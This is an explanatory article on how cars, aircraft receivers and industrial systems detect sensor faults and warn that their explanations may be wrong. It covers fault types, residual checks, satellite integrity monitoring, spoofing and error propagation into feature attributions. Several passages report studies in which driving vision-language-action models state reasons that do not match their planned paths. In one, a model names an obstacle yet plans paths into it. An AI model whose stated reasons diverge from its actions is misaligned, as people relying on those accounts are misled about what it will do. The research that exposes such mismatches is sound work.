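# How automated systems signal that their explanations are unreliable because of sensor faults or uncertainty

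## What makes an explanation unreliable

Many automated systems explain their actions to people. For example, a car displays why it is braking, a robot prints a sentence about the object it is reaching for, and an industrial controller ranks the readings behind an alarm. An explanation here is any information a system gives a person about why it acted or what it perceived. It usually depends on the same sensors as the action, so a broken sensor or bad weather can make it wrong even though the wording still reads smoothly. An explanation is unreliable when it may misstate the surroundings or the system's actual reasons for acting. A reliability warning is any message, mark or change of display that alerts the user to this.

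Suppose a car is travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) on a motorway, 60 metres behind a vehicle doing 15 metres per second, when fog stops its front camera from detecting the vehicle ahead. The driving software finds nothing in the lane, so it holds the car's speed and displays "Keeping lane: road ahead clear" on the dashboard. The driver has seen this message many times on clear days, when it was true. This time, the gap is closing at 10 metres per second, so the car will reach the other vehicle in six seconds.

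The scene is invented, but real systems produce similar sentences. *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Kim et al., 2018) lists "because there are no obstructions in the lane ahead" among the reasons its model generated. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir et al., 2026) includes a newer example, "Keep lane to continue driving since no critical agent needs attention". Vision-language-action models take in images and text and output both words and movements, in this case a planned path for the car.

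### The forms an explanation takes

A status message is a short fixed text tied to a condition, such as "front camera blocked". A feature attribution scores how much each input contributed to the output. For the car in fog, it might assign 0.7 to the lane markings, 0.2 to the current speed and 0.1 to everything else. A highlighted image, or heat map, shows these scores on the camera image, so the lane markings look bright and the grey patch hiding the other vehicle stays dark. A written reason is a sentence like the one on the dashboard.

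*A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) describes a design by Kim and colleagues that combines a heat map with a written reason. One network, the controller, predicts acceleration and changes of course, another writes the reason, and a training penalty pushes the two to attend to the same regions of the image. The phrase "because of the stop light ahead" should then appear only when the controller was also attending to the light. But this agreement doesn't ensure that either network's output matches what is on the road. In fog, both can attend to the right part of the image when nothing is visible there.

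The form of an explanation also depends on its audience. *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze, 2024) separates explanations for ordinary users, in simple language or pictures, from technical ones that show experts the algorithms and sensor data. *Sense-Assess-eXplain (SAX)* (Gadd, De Martini and colleagues, 2020) gives both versions of an imagined event in which heavy rain makes a car's camera worse at working out the car's position. The driver reads that the car has slowed because of rain and a slippery surface, which is true but leaves out the problem with the camera. The developer reads that camera positioning fell by 5% and the car switched to radar.

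### Faults and degradation

ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for vehicle electronics, separates a fault from its consequences. In the summary by Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, a fault is an abnormal condition that can make a component fail, an error is a discrepancy between a measured or computed value and the correct one, and a failure is the end of the component's intended behaviour. Their catalogue supplies a concrete case for each common kind of sensor fault:

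- Lost signal: the software that passes on a sensor's data crashes, and the data stop.
- Frozen value: a dead camera pixel shows the same dark or bright dot whatever is in front of it.
- Constant offset: a radar antenna points slightly away from the direction the software assumes.
- Slow drift: changes in temperature gradually shift the calibration of a lidar, a scanner that measures distance with laser pulses.

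Correct readings can also arrive too late. Delays in a radar's onboard processing leave the software working from an outdated list of targets.

A camera that works as designed can still deliver a poor picture in fog, which is a case of sensor degradation. Fog scatters light and cuts contrast and range, low sun saturates the image, mud on the cover leaves a blind spot, and lidars on other cars add noise. Fog affects radar much less than cameras and lidar. A separate standard, ISO 21448, addresses hazards that come from such performance limits. Possenti and colleagues use "fault" loosely for both degradation and actual faults, since both corrupt the output, and they also list combinations, such as a misaligned sensor in fog. The difference matters for a warning because the driver needs to slow down in fog but have a faulty sensor repaired.

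### Noise, bias and ignorance

Sensor readings can contain random error or bias. Random error scatters readings around the true value, and averaging reduces it. If single distance readings have a standard deviation of 2 metres, the mean of sixteen independent readings has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. Bias shifts every reading the same way, so averaging does not reduce it. A radar that points two degrees off its assumed axis places a vehicle 60 metres ahead about 2.1 metres to one side. If the vehicle is in the middle of a lane 3.5 metres wide, that error puts its centre over the line, and the reason "no vehicle in lane" would be wrong in every frame. Random error is more likely to make an explanation change from frame to frame, which a driver or a monitoring program could notice.

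Uncertainty in the model that interprets the readings can also be aleatoric, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, or epistemic, which comes from the model's lack of knowledge. A model trained almost entirely on sunny days has epistemic uncertainty about fog, which training on foggy images reduces. If the fog is so thick that an empty road and an occupied one look the same, the uncertainty is aleatoric and more foggy images will not help. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) warns against equating random error with aleatoric uncertainty and systematic error with epistemic uncertainty, since one pair of terms classifies the sources of uncertainty and the other its nature.

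The standard decomposition, averaged over possible data, is

H(Y | D) = H(Y | J, D) + I(J; Y | D)

Given the data so far, uncertainty about the answer to a question such as "is there a vehicle ahead?" has two parts. The aleatoric part would remain even for someone who knew J, a hidden fact that bears on the answer, and the epistemic part is how much knowing J would reduce the uncertainty. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that more data does not always remove the epistemic part, contrary to what textbooks say. In the paper's construction, all training examples come from one situation, where the labels are coin flips, while in another situation the label equals J. Uncertainty about the second situation stays at one bit however many examples are added from the first, but a single observation from the second removes it.

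Similarly, in thick fog, another thousand camera frames may do nothing to resolve a doubt that one radar echo would settle. *JUCAL* (2026) would probably classify this doubt as aleatoric uncertainty, noting that supposedly irreducible noise can shrink when additional features are measured. The label depends on how one frames the problem, but the remedy is a different sensor either way. Young also proves that under some training regimes, disagreement among separately trained copies of a model, a common measure of ignorance, falls to zero while the ignorance remains. This is a problem for anyone building a warning on that measure.

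### False reasons and unfaithful reasons

The dashboard message "Road ahead clear" is false when there is a vehicle on the road, but it can still be faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines an explanation as faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process, and plausible if it convinces people. If the software held its speed because it detected no vehicle, the message is faithful even though the perception was mistaken. If the software merely continued the speed of the last few seconds and would have displayed the same text regardless, the message is also unfaithful. An explanation can be unfaithful even when the condition it cites is real. For example, a car may slow "because of fog" in real fog when the actual trigger was a speed limit stored in its map.

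The two defects need different checks. A working radar can expose the false sentence, but neither perfect sensors nor human readers can detect that a stated reason had nothing to do with the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement measures only plausibility, because a person who already understood the model would not need the explanation. They prefer to test the model itself. For example, a heat map shows which parts of the input supposedly mattered, so one can erase those parts and see whether the decision changes. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect no method to be faithful everywhere, and propose grading faithfulness by degree.

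Manalu and colleagues ran tests of this kind on four driving models. They changed the meaning of a model's written reason, for example by turning "nudge left" into "nudge right", and measured how much more the planned path moved than it did after a harmless paraphrase. They expressed the result as a percentage of the shift caused by blanking the cameras. In NVIDIA's Alpamayo-1.5, changes of meaning moved the path by 14% to 19%. Two other models, AutoVLA and ORION, depended more on having some text than on its content. Changes of meaning moved their paths by about 3% on average, while deleting the text or replacing it with filler moved them by about 16%.

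The same team checked whether each car's path matched its stated reason. It did in 71 of 155 scenes for Alpamayo-1.5, roughly what a coin toss would give, and in 187 of 202 for AutoVLA. But changing AutoVLA's words hardly changes its path, so the two probably agree because of a common earlier cause. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) state formally in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* that consistency between observation, reason and action is necessary for faithfulness but does not prove it, because the model may compute the action by a route that bypasses the text.

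Studies disagree on how weak the link is between the written reason and the car's path. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) found that the reason had no measurable influence on Alpamayo-1.5's path in any configuration, while Manalu and colleagues found a modest influence. Both found that the cameras had much more influence. *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026) also cites an experiment on a sibling model, Alpamayo-R1, in which small changes to the image changed the car's actions, even causing collisions, but left the stated reason unchanged.

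### Right and wrong decisions, right and wrong reasons

*Fool Me Once?* (2024), a study of clinical decision support, paired correct and incorrect advice with both correct and incorrect explanations. The same four combinations apply to driving if a correct explanation is one whose statement about the road is true.

| | Explanation right | Explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Decision right** | The car slows in fog and displays "Slowing: vehicle ahead." | Radar keeps the car at a safe distance while text based on the camera reads "Road ahead clear." |
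| **Decision wrong** | The car displays "Stopping for vehicle ahead" and drives on. | The car holds its speed towards the hidden vehicle and displays "Road ahead clear." |

An explanation is unreliable when it doesn't match what the system plans to do. In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) placed a stationary obstacle in the lane of a simulated car driven by Alpamayo-1.5. A simple decoder could detect the obstacle from the model's internal representation almost perfectly, and the model's written reason often named it, yet 58.1% of the planned paths ran into it. The plans mostly followed the car's recent speed. In another test, turning a stopped vehicle 8 metres ahead from lengthwise to broadside raised the share of written reasons that demanded a stop from 10.4% to 99.0%, but changed the planned distance by only 0.41 metres. Because the turn also altered the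 image, the team treats this result as supporting evidence only.

A true explanation can make a bad decision more persuasive. In the clinical study, people were 10.1% more likely to agree with wrong advice when it came with a comparatively correct explanation than when it came with none. When a driving system makes the right decision but gives a wrong reason, no accident draws attention to the error, and each uneventful trip can lead the driver to rely more on its explanations.

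### Three messages that sound alike

A dashboard in fog could show any of these:

- "Front camera fault" describes the hardware.
- "Low confidence in this manoeuvre" describes the decision.
- "The reason shown may be wrong" describes the explanation.

Sensor faults, uncertainty and unfaithful explanations can each occur without the others. A dead rear camera need not affect a decision about the road ahead or the reason given for it. A car's system may be unable to tell whether a grey shape is a vehicle, slow the car down, and correctly display that it slowed because of an unidentified shape. An explanation for staying in lane can be unfaithful even on an empty, straight road where staying in lane is clearly right.

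A model's confidence in a decision is only a partial guide to whether its explanation is reliable. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports strong correlations between a model's epistemic uncertainty and how stable and faithful its explanations are. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) examines SHAP, a widely used feature attribution method that can rank the inputs differently when run repeatedly on the same model and the same case. The rankings generally varied more for uncertain predictions, but for some predictions with a probability of at least 0.9, or at most 0.1, they differed between runs about as much as random ones, or more. The findings are compatible because a correlation across many cases allows for bad exceptions, and because the first paper measures disagreement among models while the second uses predicted probability. Flagging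 low-confidence decisions will therefore identify some bad explanations and miss others. Even calibrated confidence, where decisions rated 90% certain are right about 90% of the time, measures only the reliability of the decision.

An explanation can also mislead by leaving out the system's uncertainty. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) points out that an explanation of a highly uncertain prediction can convey false confidence. For example, a dashboard in fog would do this if it reported "no vehicle" without showing that the software rated that conclusion at 55%.

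### What a working warning needs

For the driver in the fog to benefit, five things have to happen in order:

1. Detect: the system registers that the camera's view has degraded.
2. Trace: it works out that "road ahead clear" depends on that camera.
3. Decide: it judges the problem serious enough to justify a warning.
4. Tell: it withdraws or marks the sentence in a form the driver can see or hear.
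5. Understand: the driver grasps what the warning means while there is still time to act.

The "sense, assess, explain" scheme of Gadd and colleagues is a forerunner of systems that flag unreliable explanations. Their vehicle assesses its own perception and navigation and reports on both, but it does not assess its explanations, and the paper lists evaluating them as an open issue. To turn a sensor alarm into a reliability warning, a system must trace the fault to the explanations that depend on that sensor. Otherwise, the dashboard can show "front camera degraded" and "road ahead clear" at the same time.

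If any one step fails, the whole chain fails. If each of the five steps works nine times in ten, independently of the others, the chain works 59% of the time. The steps must also finish in time for the driver to brake. Braking at 5 metres per second squared, the car needs 10 metres of the gap to match the speed of the vehicle ahead, so braking must begin within five seconds of the camera losing sight of that vehicle. All five steps, and the movement of the driver's foot to the brake, have to fit into those five seconds.

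## How a system detects that its sensors are faulty or degraded

The driver in the fog has five seconds to start braking, so the car's software must detect within a fraction of that time that the camera can no longer see the road. It has to check each reading against something such as a physical limit, a prediction or another sensor's reading, because it has no information about the road except what its sensors provide.

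### Limits and predictions

A range limit rejects values that are physically impossible or beyond what the sensor can measure, such as a distance of 900 metres from a radar that reaches 250 metres. A rate limit rejects changes that are too fast. If a radar measures the gap to the vehicle ahead twenty times a second and two successive readings differ by 12 metres, the gap would have to change by 240 metres per second, so at least one reading is wrong. A frozen value passes both tests, since it stays in range and never jumps. Software can catch it by checking for too little variation, because the last digits of a working sensor's readings usually flicker with noise. None of these three tests can catch a constant offset, such as a radar that always reads 2 metres too high.

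Catching an offset takes an expected value. The difference between the measured value y and the expected value ŷ is the residual:

r = y − ŷ

The check raises an alarm when the size of the residual r exceeds a threshold, which engineers usually set as a multiple of the residual's normal scatter. If the errors in y and ŷ are independent, that scatter is √(σ_y² + σ_ŷ²), where each σ is a standard deviation. If both standard deviations are 0.5 metres, the scatter is about 0.7 metres, and a threshold of three times the scatter is about 2.1 metres.

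Suppose the gap is 60 metres and closing at 10 metres per second when the radar freezes. A simple motion model predicts 59.5 metres at the next reading and 59 at the one after, while the radar stays at 60. The residual passes the 2.1-metre alarm threshold after about a fifth of a second. This works only if the model keeps predicting from the last trusted gap. If it restarts from each new radar reading, it always predicts 59.5 metres, the residual stays at 0.5 metres, and the alarm never sounds. A large residual also doesn't show whether the radar or the model is wrong. The vehicle ahead may have accelerated, which would make the model's prediction wrong even though the radar is working.

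### Three sensors, one of them offset

When two sensors that measure the same quantity disagree, the system cannot tell from their readings alone which is at fault. With a third sensor, it can take a vote. Suppose that on a clear day a radar, a lidar and a stereo camera all measure a true gap of 60 metres, each with random error of 0.5 metres (one standard deviation), and that the camera also has a constant offset of 3 metres. The system calculates the expected value for each sensor as the mean of the other two sensors' readings.

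| Sensor | Reading (m) | Mean of the other two (m) | Residual (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | 60.3 | 61.45 | −1.15 |
| Lidar | 59.9 | 61.65 | −1.75 |
| Stereo camera | 63.0 | 60.10 | +2.90 |

A single reading has a variance of σ² and the mean of two has a variance of σ²/2, so the residual's standard deviation is σ√1.5, or 0.61 metres. Three standard deviations is 1.84 metres. Only the camera's residual exceeds that, although the camera's offset has also pushed the residuals of the two healthy sensors well away from zero.

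This threshold often misses smaller offsets. If the random errors are normally distributed, it detects a 3-metre offset in 97% of readings, a 1.84-metre offset in half of them and a 1-metre offset in about 9%. A lower threshold would detect more, but this one is already too low for practical use. With three residuals tested twenty times a second, random errors alone would set off an alarm about every six seconds. A threshold of five standard deviations, or 3.06 metres, would give about one false alarm in eight hours of driving but would detect a 3-metre offset in fewer than half of the readings.

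Averaging readings eases the trade-off but takes longer. With sixteen readings, the three-standard-deviation threshold shrinks to 0.46 metres, and a 1-metre offset almost always exceeds it. Collecting them takes 0.8 seconds, a sixth of the time the driver in the fog has.

### Checking a camera image

A camera image has no single correct value to compare with, so software looks for signs of a bad picture. Glare shows up as many pixels at maximum brightness, and mud as a patch that stays the same while the rest of the scene moves. The loss of contrast in fog is uneven. In uniform fog, an object's contrast with the background falls exponentially with its distance d:

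C(d) = C₀ e^(−βd)

Here C₀ is the contrast in clear air and β measures the density of the fog. If 5% of the contrast remains at 50 metres, β is 0.06 per metre. A lane marking 10 metres ahead keeps 55% of its contrast, while a vehicle 60 metres ahead keeps less than 3%. A check that averages contrast over the whole image could therefore pass while the vehicle is invisible. It is safer to test the part of the image where the distant road should be.

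A snowfield or the back of a white lorry also has little contrast, so image checks need support from other sources. Gadd and colleagues proposed using scanning radar, microphones in the wheel arches, satellite images and rain maps from weather services. In their hypothetical rainstorm, the sound of the tyres reveals a change in the road surface and a weather service confirms the rain, so the car does not have to diagnose its cameras from their images alone. They also planned to use the car's past performance in a place to predict how well it can locate itself there. They did not want to depend on standard neural networks' estimates of their own uncertainty, which they describe as typically overconfident.

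### Integrity monitoring in satellite navigation

Aviation has developed these checks furthest, because a pilot descending through cloud cannot verify a satellite position by eye. Its term for the goal is integrity, which Navipedia's *Integrity* (2011) explains as how far users can trust the information, together with the system's ability to warn them in time. Four terms make this precise:

- The alert limit is the largest position error that the operation can tolerate.
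- The protection level is a computed bound that the true error has only a tiny, specified probability of exceeding.
- The time to alert is the longest permitted delay between the error becoming too large and the alert.
- Hazardously misleading information is a position whose error exceeds the alert limit while the system still counts as available.

*Integrity Lessons from the WAAS Integrity Performance Panel* (Walter, Enge and DeCleene, 2012) uses the last term more strictly, for any true error larger than the protection level.

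The aircraft cannot measure its true position error, so it compares the protection level with the alert limit. ESA's *Aircraft integrity* (2020) shows the protection level as circles around the aircraft that contain everywhere it might be, and the alert limit as wider circles around those. If the inner circles grow to reach the outer ones, the system raises an alarm, even though the displayed position may be accurate.

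The textbook chapter *Satellite Based Augmentation Systems (SBAS)* gives the formula for height:

vertical protection level = 5.33 × σ_v

The standard deviation σ_v combines cautious estimates of the errors from satellite clocks and orbits, two layers of the atmosphere, and the aircraft's own receiver. The factor 5.33 makes the bound cover 99.99999% of errors. One common type of approach guides an aircraft to 250 feet above the ground with a vertical alert limit of 50 metres, so σ_v can be at most 9.4 metres. A σ_v of 6 metres gives a protection level of 32 metres, which allows the approach, but 10 metres gives 53 metres, which rules it out. The bound is much wider than typical errors to allow for rare faults. In WAAS, the North American system, vertical errors are typically below 1.2 metres 95% of the time.

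WAAS has 38 ground stations at precisely surveyed positions, so each station can measure the error in a satellite's signal. The system must alert aircraft within six seconds. A receiver can also run its own residual test, called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), which Aviation Week's *Spoofing* describes as a consistency check on redundant satellite measurements. Four satellites are enough to fix a position and correct the receiver's clock. A fifth lets the receiver detect a fault, and a sixth lets it identify the faulty satellite. Boeing (2026) expects the first certifiable standard for receivers that combine two frequencies with several satellite constellations to arrive in early 2027 and to include an advanced version of RAIM.

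The fault rate determines how good the monitoring has to be. According to Inside GNSS, the GPS commitment is at most one fault per satellite in 100,000 hours, counting faults that affect satellites individually. For a 150-second approach with eight satellites in view, that allows a fault in about one in 300,000 approaches. The integrity target is one in 10 million, so if every such fault were dangerous, monitoring would have to catch at least 97% of them.

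Walter and colleagues also show why checking only the final position is not enough. In their example, an aircraft uses signals from eight satellites, one of which is wrong by 25 metres. The calculated height is off by only about 4 metres, well within the protection level of 33.3 metres, so the position looks acceptable. If the aircraft then loses a different satellite, low on the horizon, the faulty signal has more effect on the calculated height, and the error jumps to just over 50 metres. The protection level rises only to 48.6 metres, so the approach still appears to be allowed. A check on the faulty satellite's own signal would have caught the problem immediately, since 25 metres is more than ten times its normal scatter. Cars that merge several sensors into one estimate face the same risk, because the estimate can remain accurate despite a faulty sensor until another sensor drops out.

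### Keeping the warning attached to the data

Detecting a fault is of little use unless the system reports it along with the reading. WAAS sends a number from 0 to 15 for each satellite. Values up to 13 stand for increasingly large error bounds, 14 means "Not Monitored" because the satellite could not be checked, and 15 means "Do Not Use" because it may be faulty. Aircraft must leave out the satellite if the value is 14 or 15. For precise vertical guidance, a receiver must also treat a message as expired after two update periods. The message format in *Draft UpRev Partial IS-GPS-200N+003+RFC519* (2024), a proposed change to the GPS signal specification, includes a one-bit "alert" flag.

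Readings from ordinary sensors carry similar flags. On ARINC 429, a data link common in airliners, each numerical value has a two-bit status that indicates normal operation, a functional test, missing data or a failure. OPC UA, a widespread standard in industrial control, marks each value as good, uncertain or bad. A more detailed code can indicate that updates have stopped and the value is the last usable one.

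A program that writes explanations can easily lose these flags. Suppose a tank's thermometer is disconnected after reading 78 °C, and the control system keeps that value but marks it as uncertain. Feature attribution methods generally take a table of numbers, so the programmer copies only the 78 and not its status. The operator then reads "Cooling valve opened because tank temperature is 78 °C", although the tank may now be much hotter or cooler.

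A car's object-detection software turns each camera frame into a list of objects, and the list is empty both on a clear road and in fog that hides everything. A program that writes explanations from this list can't distinguish the two cases, so it produces "Road ahead clear" in both. To distinguish them, the list would also need to include how far the camera could see. More generally, a system could give each explanation the status of the least reliable reading behind it. In a plant with thousands of sensors, this rule would mark almost every explanation as unreliable unless it covered only the readings that influenced the output.

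### Monitors that compare a vehicle's parts

Gilpin (2020), in *Anomaly Detection Through Explanations*, built a system that detects faults in a vehicle by having its parts exchange reasons for their outputs. It first translates each part's output into simple statements, such as "object 4 is large and moving". A monitor for each part then tests its statements against common-sense rules and gives a verdict with reasons. Finally, a program called the synthesizer resolves conflicts between the parts according to a list of priorities, of which Gilpin implemented only the first, passenger safety.

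On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle. The car's radar and lidar had detected the pedestrian about six seconds before impact. Its software classified the pedestrian first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle. It determined that emergency braking was needed 1.3 seconds before impact, but Uber had disabled emergency braking while the car was under computer control, and the system was not designed to alert the human operator.

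In Gilpin's simulation of the crash, the vision monitor judges the changing labels unreasonable because one object cannot be all three. The lidar monitor finds a large moving object that the car should avoid. The synthesizer gives less weight to the vision system's labels but keeps its evidence that something is there, and recommends that the car slow down and veer. Its summary includes the sentence "The vision system is inconsistent", so a person reading it can see that a sensor system is in doubt. The simulation shows that the reasoning works on a known case. Gilpin set the changing labels by hand and adjusted the lidar data because the simulator could not show a pedestrian with a bicycle.

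Gilpin's second test measured accuracy on 18,538 labelled objects from nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings. Gilpin corrupted half of the objects in each frame by swapping their labels or altering their sizes. For example, when a pedestrian was relabelled as a traffic cone, the system flagged it as too tall for a cone.

| Method | Correct | False alarms | Missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
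| Report every monitor's complaint | 85.6% | 7.1% | 7.3% |
| Always prefer one part | 88.9% | 7.9% | 3.2% |
| Synthesizer with safety priority | 93.5% | 4.8% | 1.7% |

These figures are shares of all the objects, about half of which were corrupted, so the synthesizer caught roughly 97% of the errors and wrongly flagged about 10% of the uncorrupted objects. On a real road, where far fewer than half of the labels are wrong, most of its alarms would be false. The method also depends on errors looking odd. An empty road is plausible, so common-sense rules would not flag "no vehicle ahead" in fog unless another sensor had detected the vehicle.

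### The Magdeburg shuttle

Researchers in Magdeburg studied how to handle the effects of bad weather on sensor data in AULA-KI, a German project that ran from October 2022 to September 2025. ifak's *AULA-KI*, the page of a partner institute, lists three technical aims: measure the quality of sensor data, remove the effects of weather from it, and use other sources of position when that fails. The design also passes detected weather to the decision-making components, according to the University of Magdeburg's *AULA-KI*. heise online's *Autonomous vehicles* reports that the vehicle reacts automatically when data quality falls below a set threshold.

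University of Magdeburg's *KI zieht die Notbremse* (2026) describes a test of part of the system on a six-passenger shuttle with eight lidars and two cameras. The software detected fog very reliably but could correct for it only to a limited extent. It also detected rain and snow, whose drops and flakes can look like obstacles to a sensor, and partly corrected for them. It recognised dense vegetation too, which in places blocked the sensors so heavily that the shuttle could not safely continue.

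The main response the team implemented was a controlled stop. In extreme conditions, the shuttle sometimes stood still as a precaution, which the project leader, Christoph Steup, called both a strong scientific result and a task for further development. The university's announcement gives no detection rates or count of needless stops, so "very reliably" is hard to compare with other systems. Still, the project supports the idea that a vehicle can recognise bad data even when it cannot repair them. Stopping is reasonable for a slow shuttle on a test site, but a car on a motorway would often need a different response.

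### Faults with a shared cause

Redundant sensors guard against faults only if they fail separately. In the three-sensor example, suppose the radar and lidar data both arrive 0.3 seconds late while the gap is closing at 10 metres per second. Both sensors read 3 metres too far. The camera is correct but has the largest residual, so the vote excludes it.

Safety arguments for self-driving cars often rely on sensors making errors independently. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) sets a target of at most one accident caused by the car's own errors in a billion hours. Proving that directly would take more than a billion hours of test driving, so the paper assumes that some pairs of sensors have completely uncorrelated errors. If each of two independent sensors makes a dangerous error in one hour out of 32,000, both do so in the same hour about once in a billion hours.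 But if 1% of those errors have a shared cause, such as heavy spray, the joint rate is about 300 times higher.

Spoofing, the deliberate broadcast of false satellite signals, is a shared cause of error. Garmin's *Suspected Spoofing* notes that when a receiver is completely spoofed, all the signals it uses are affected, so they can agree with one another and still be wrong. The US aviation regulator, FAA (2015), rated RAIM only partially effective against spoofing and warned that a false position could reach pilots' displays without any flag. A speaker quoted by NBAA (2024), the US business aviation association, described the data as incorrect "but still considered valid", which makes the validity flag misleading.

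A false GPS position can also trigger false warnings. Hunt's *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* describes crews who heard "Terrain ahead. Pull up!" at safe altitudes because the ground-proximity warning system had locked onto a false signal. A workgroup report from ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, says this system can keep malfunctioning after GPS returns, and that frequent false alerts are making crews treat the risk as normal.

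Pilots can sometimes catch spoofing by comparing their satellite-based position with heading, altitude and other instrument readings that do not depend on satellites. AVweb's *FAA Updates GNSS Interference Guide Months After First Release* reports that the updated guide also lists sudden time shifts and disagreements between positions as signs of spoofing. Spider's Web's *Piloci dostaną ostrzeżenie o fałszywym GPS. Europa rozwija kluczowy system* (2026) reports that Europe is developing JASPER, an automatic aid meant to recognise suspicious signals and show a warning in the cockpit.

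### Slow drift and unfamiliar conditions

Checks that compare a sensor's reading with its own recent readings miss gradual drift. If a distance sensor drifts by a centimetre per reading, twenty times a second, it is 3 metres off after 15 seconds, though no single change looks suspicious. The SBAS chapter records two cases in which a GPS satellite's clock gained errors of about a metre per minute for roughly an hour. Ground stations can detect such errors because their own positions are fixed and have been surveyed.

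A fixed reference does not always reveal whether a sensor is faulty. WAAS must estimate small delays inside its receivers at the same time as delays in the upper atmosphere. Walter and colleagues explain that a sudden change in the equipment may be easy to see, but a change as slow as those in the atmosphere is hard to distinguish from them. Similarly, when a car camera's view dims gradually at dusk, the cause is hard to identify because dirt on the cover and fading daylight darken the image in much the same way.

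Conditions absent from the available data are even harder to handle, because engineers use that data to choose the detector's thresholds. Walter and colleagues warn that small data sets rarely contain rare events, and they ask for measurements from the worst conditions, such as the peak of the eleven-year solar cycle. The same concern applies to a fog detector trained mainly on artificial fog, which the Magdeburg team used in at least one demonstration.

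WAAS allows for disturbances that its stations may not detect. It assumes more random error than it measures, adds a further margin where measurements are sparse, and keeps its storm alarms on for some time after the atmosphere seems calm. Even with these precautions, disturbed conditions in the upper atmosphere reduce the time vertical guidance is available over North America by less than 0.5%.

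## How sensor error changes an explanation computed from a model

When a sensor error is too small to set off a detector's alarm, the driving software treats the reading as correct, and an explanation computed from that reading contains the error too. If the explanation is numerical, like a feature attribution, engineers can calculate the size of the error in the explanation.

### Error propagation

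Let e(x) be the explanation for a set of readings x, for example one contribution per sensor. Suppose the readings contain random errors Δx that average zero. Their covariance matrix Σ has each sensor's error variance on its diagonal, and its other entries record whether two sensors' errors tend to move together. If the errors are small, the explanation changes roughly in proportion to them:

e(x + Δx) ≈ e(x) + J Δx

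Each entry of the matrix J is the change in one number of the explanation per unit change in one reading. Since e(x) is fixed, all the scatter comes from J Δx. Its covariance is the average of (J Δx)(J Δx)ᵀ, and the constant J comes outside the average, which leaves

Cov(e) ≈ J Σ Jᵀ

This first-order rule assumes that the explanation changes linearly with the readings near their current values. The alternative is sampling, in which a program adds random noise to the readings, recomputes the explanation, repeats this a thousand times or more and measures the spread of the results. Sampling also works when the relationship is curved or its slope changes suddenly, where the first-order rule can fail. Suppose an attribution counts a reading b only when it exceeds 8, and b is 5 with a standard deviation of 3. The slope at 5 is zero, so the rule gives an uncertainty of zero, although the true value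 has a 16% chance of being above 8.

The rule often takes less computation than sampling. With nine readings, estimating J by nudging each input in turn means computing the explanation ten times. The same J works for any noise level, whereas sampling needs new computations for each one. But a colour image of only 28 by 28 pixels needs 2,353 computations, so this way of finding J is impractical for a real camera.

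### A risk score with one bad sensor

Suppose a car computes a risk score of 0.5a + 0.3b and brakes when the score exceeds 2. A radar supplies a = 4 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and a camera in fog supplies b = 5 with a standard deviation of 3. The errors are independent and normally distributed. The score is 3.5, so the car brakes. Of that score, 2.0 comes from a and 1.5 from b, so the dashboard displays the reason as "mainly because of a".

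Here J has 0.5 and 0.3 on its diagonal and Σ has 0.04 and 9, so J Σ Jᵀ has 0.01 and 0.81. The contributions are therefore 2.0 ± 0.1 and 1.5 ± 0.9. The rule is exact here because the score is a weighted sum. *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data* (Jia and Pei, 2026), which is about paying data suppliers who send random samples of their records, derives the same variance, w²σ², for the contribution of an input with weight w and variance σ².

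The braking decision is wrong if the true score is 2 or less. The score is 1.5 above that limit with a standard deviation of √0.82, or about 0.91, so this happens about 5% of the time. The stated reason is wrong if b's true contribution is larger than a's. The gap between their contributions is only 0.5, with the same standard deviation, so the reason is wrong about 29% of the time.

| Standard deviation of b | Contribution of b | Braking is wrong | "Mainly because of a" is wrong |
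|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 ± 0.9 | 5% | 29% |
| 1 | 1.5 ± 0.3 | 1 in a million | 6% |
| 0.2 | 1.5 ± 0.06 | practically never | 1 in 100,000 |

In the middle row, checking the decision would reveal no problem, but the reason is wrong in about 1 in 18 cases because the decision and the reason depend on different margins.

Errors with a shared cause affect the braking decision and the reason given for it differently. If the errors in a and b have a correlation of 0.8, they partly add up in the score and partly cancel in the gap between the contributions. With b at ± 3, the chance of wrong braking rises from 4.9% to 6.3%, while the chance of a wrong reason falls from 29% to 27%.

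A similar effect appears when the uncertainty lies in the model. Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects*, compute the covariance of attributions across an ensemble, a set of separately trained copies of a model. They prove that if each copy's attributions add up to its output, the entries of the covariance matrix add up to the variance of the prediction. Negative entries can cancel positive ones, so the prediction can have zero variance even when the copies' attributions differ completely. This happens, for example, if half the copies credit only input a, the other half credit only input b, and all of them reach the same score.

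### Attribution methods that hide the error

Chiaburu, Bießmann and Haußer (2025), in *Uncertainty Propagation in XAI*, tested the first-order rule against sampling. They trained one small network to recognise handwritten digits and another to predict cars' fuel economy from nine features. They added normally distributed noise either to the inputs or the weights of the final layer, with standard deviations from one millionth to 0.5. For five attribution methods, they compared the spread the rule predicted with the spread they found by sampling, averaged over ten cases from each dataset.

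To compare methods with different scales, they defined the mean uncertainty in the explanation:

MUE = Tr(Σₑ) / (m ‖e‖²)

Here Σₑ is the explanation's covariance matrix, its trace Tr is the sum of the variances, m is the number of values in the explanation, and ‖e‖² is the sum of their squares. For the risk score with the bad camera, the MUE is 0.82 / (2 × 6.25), or 0.066. With b at ± 0.2, it is 0.001.

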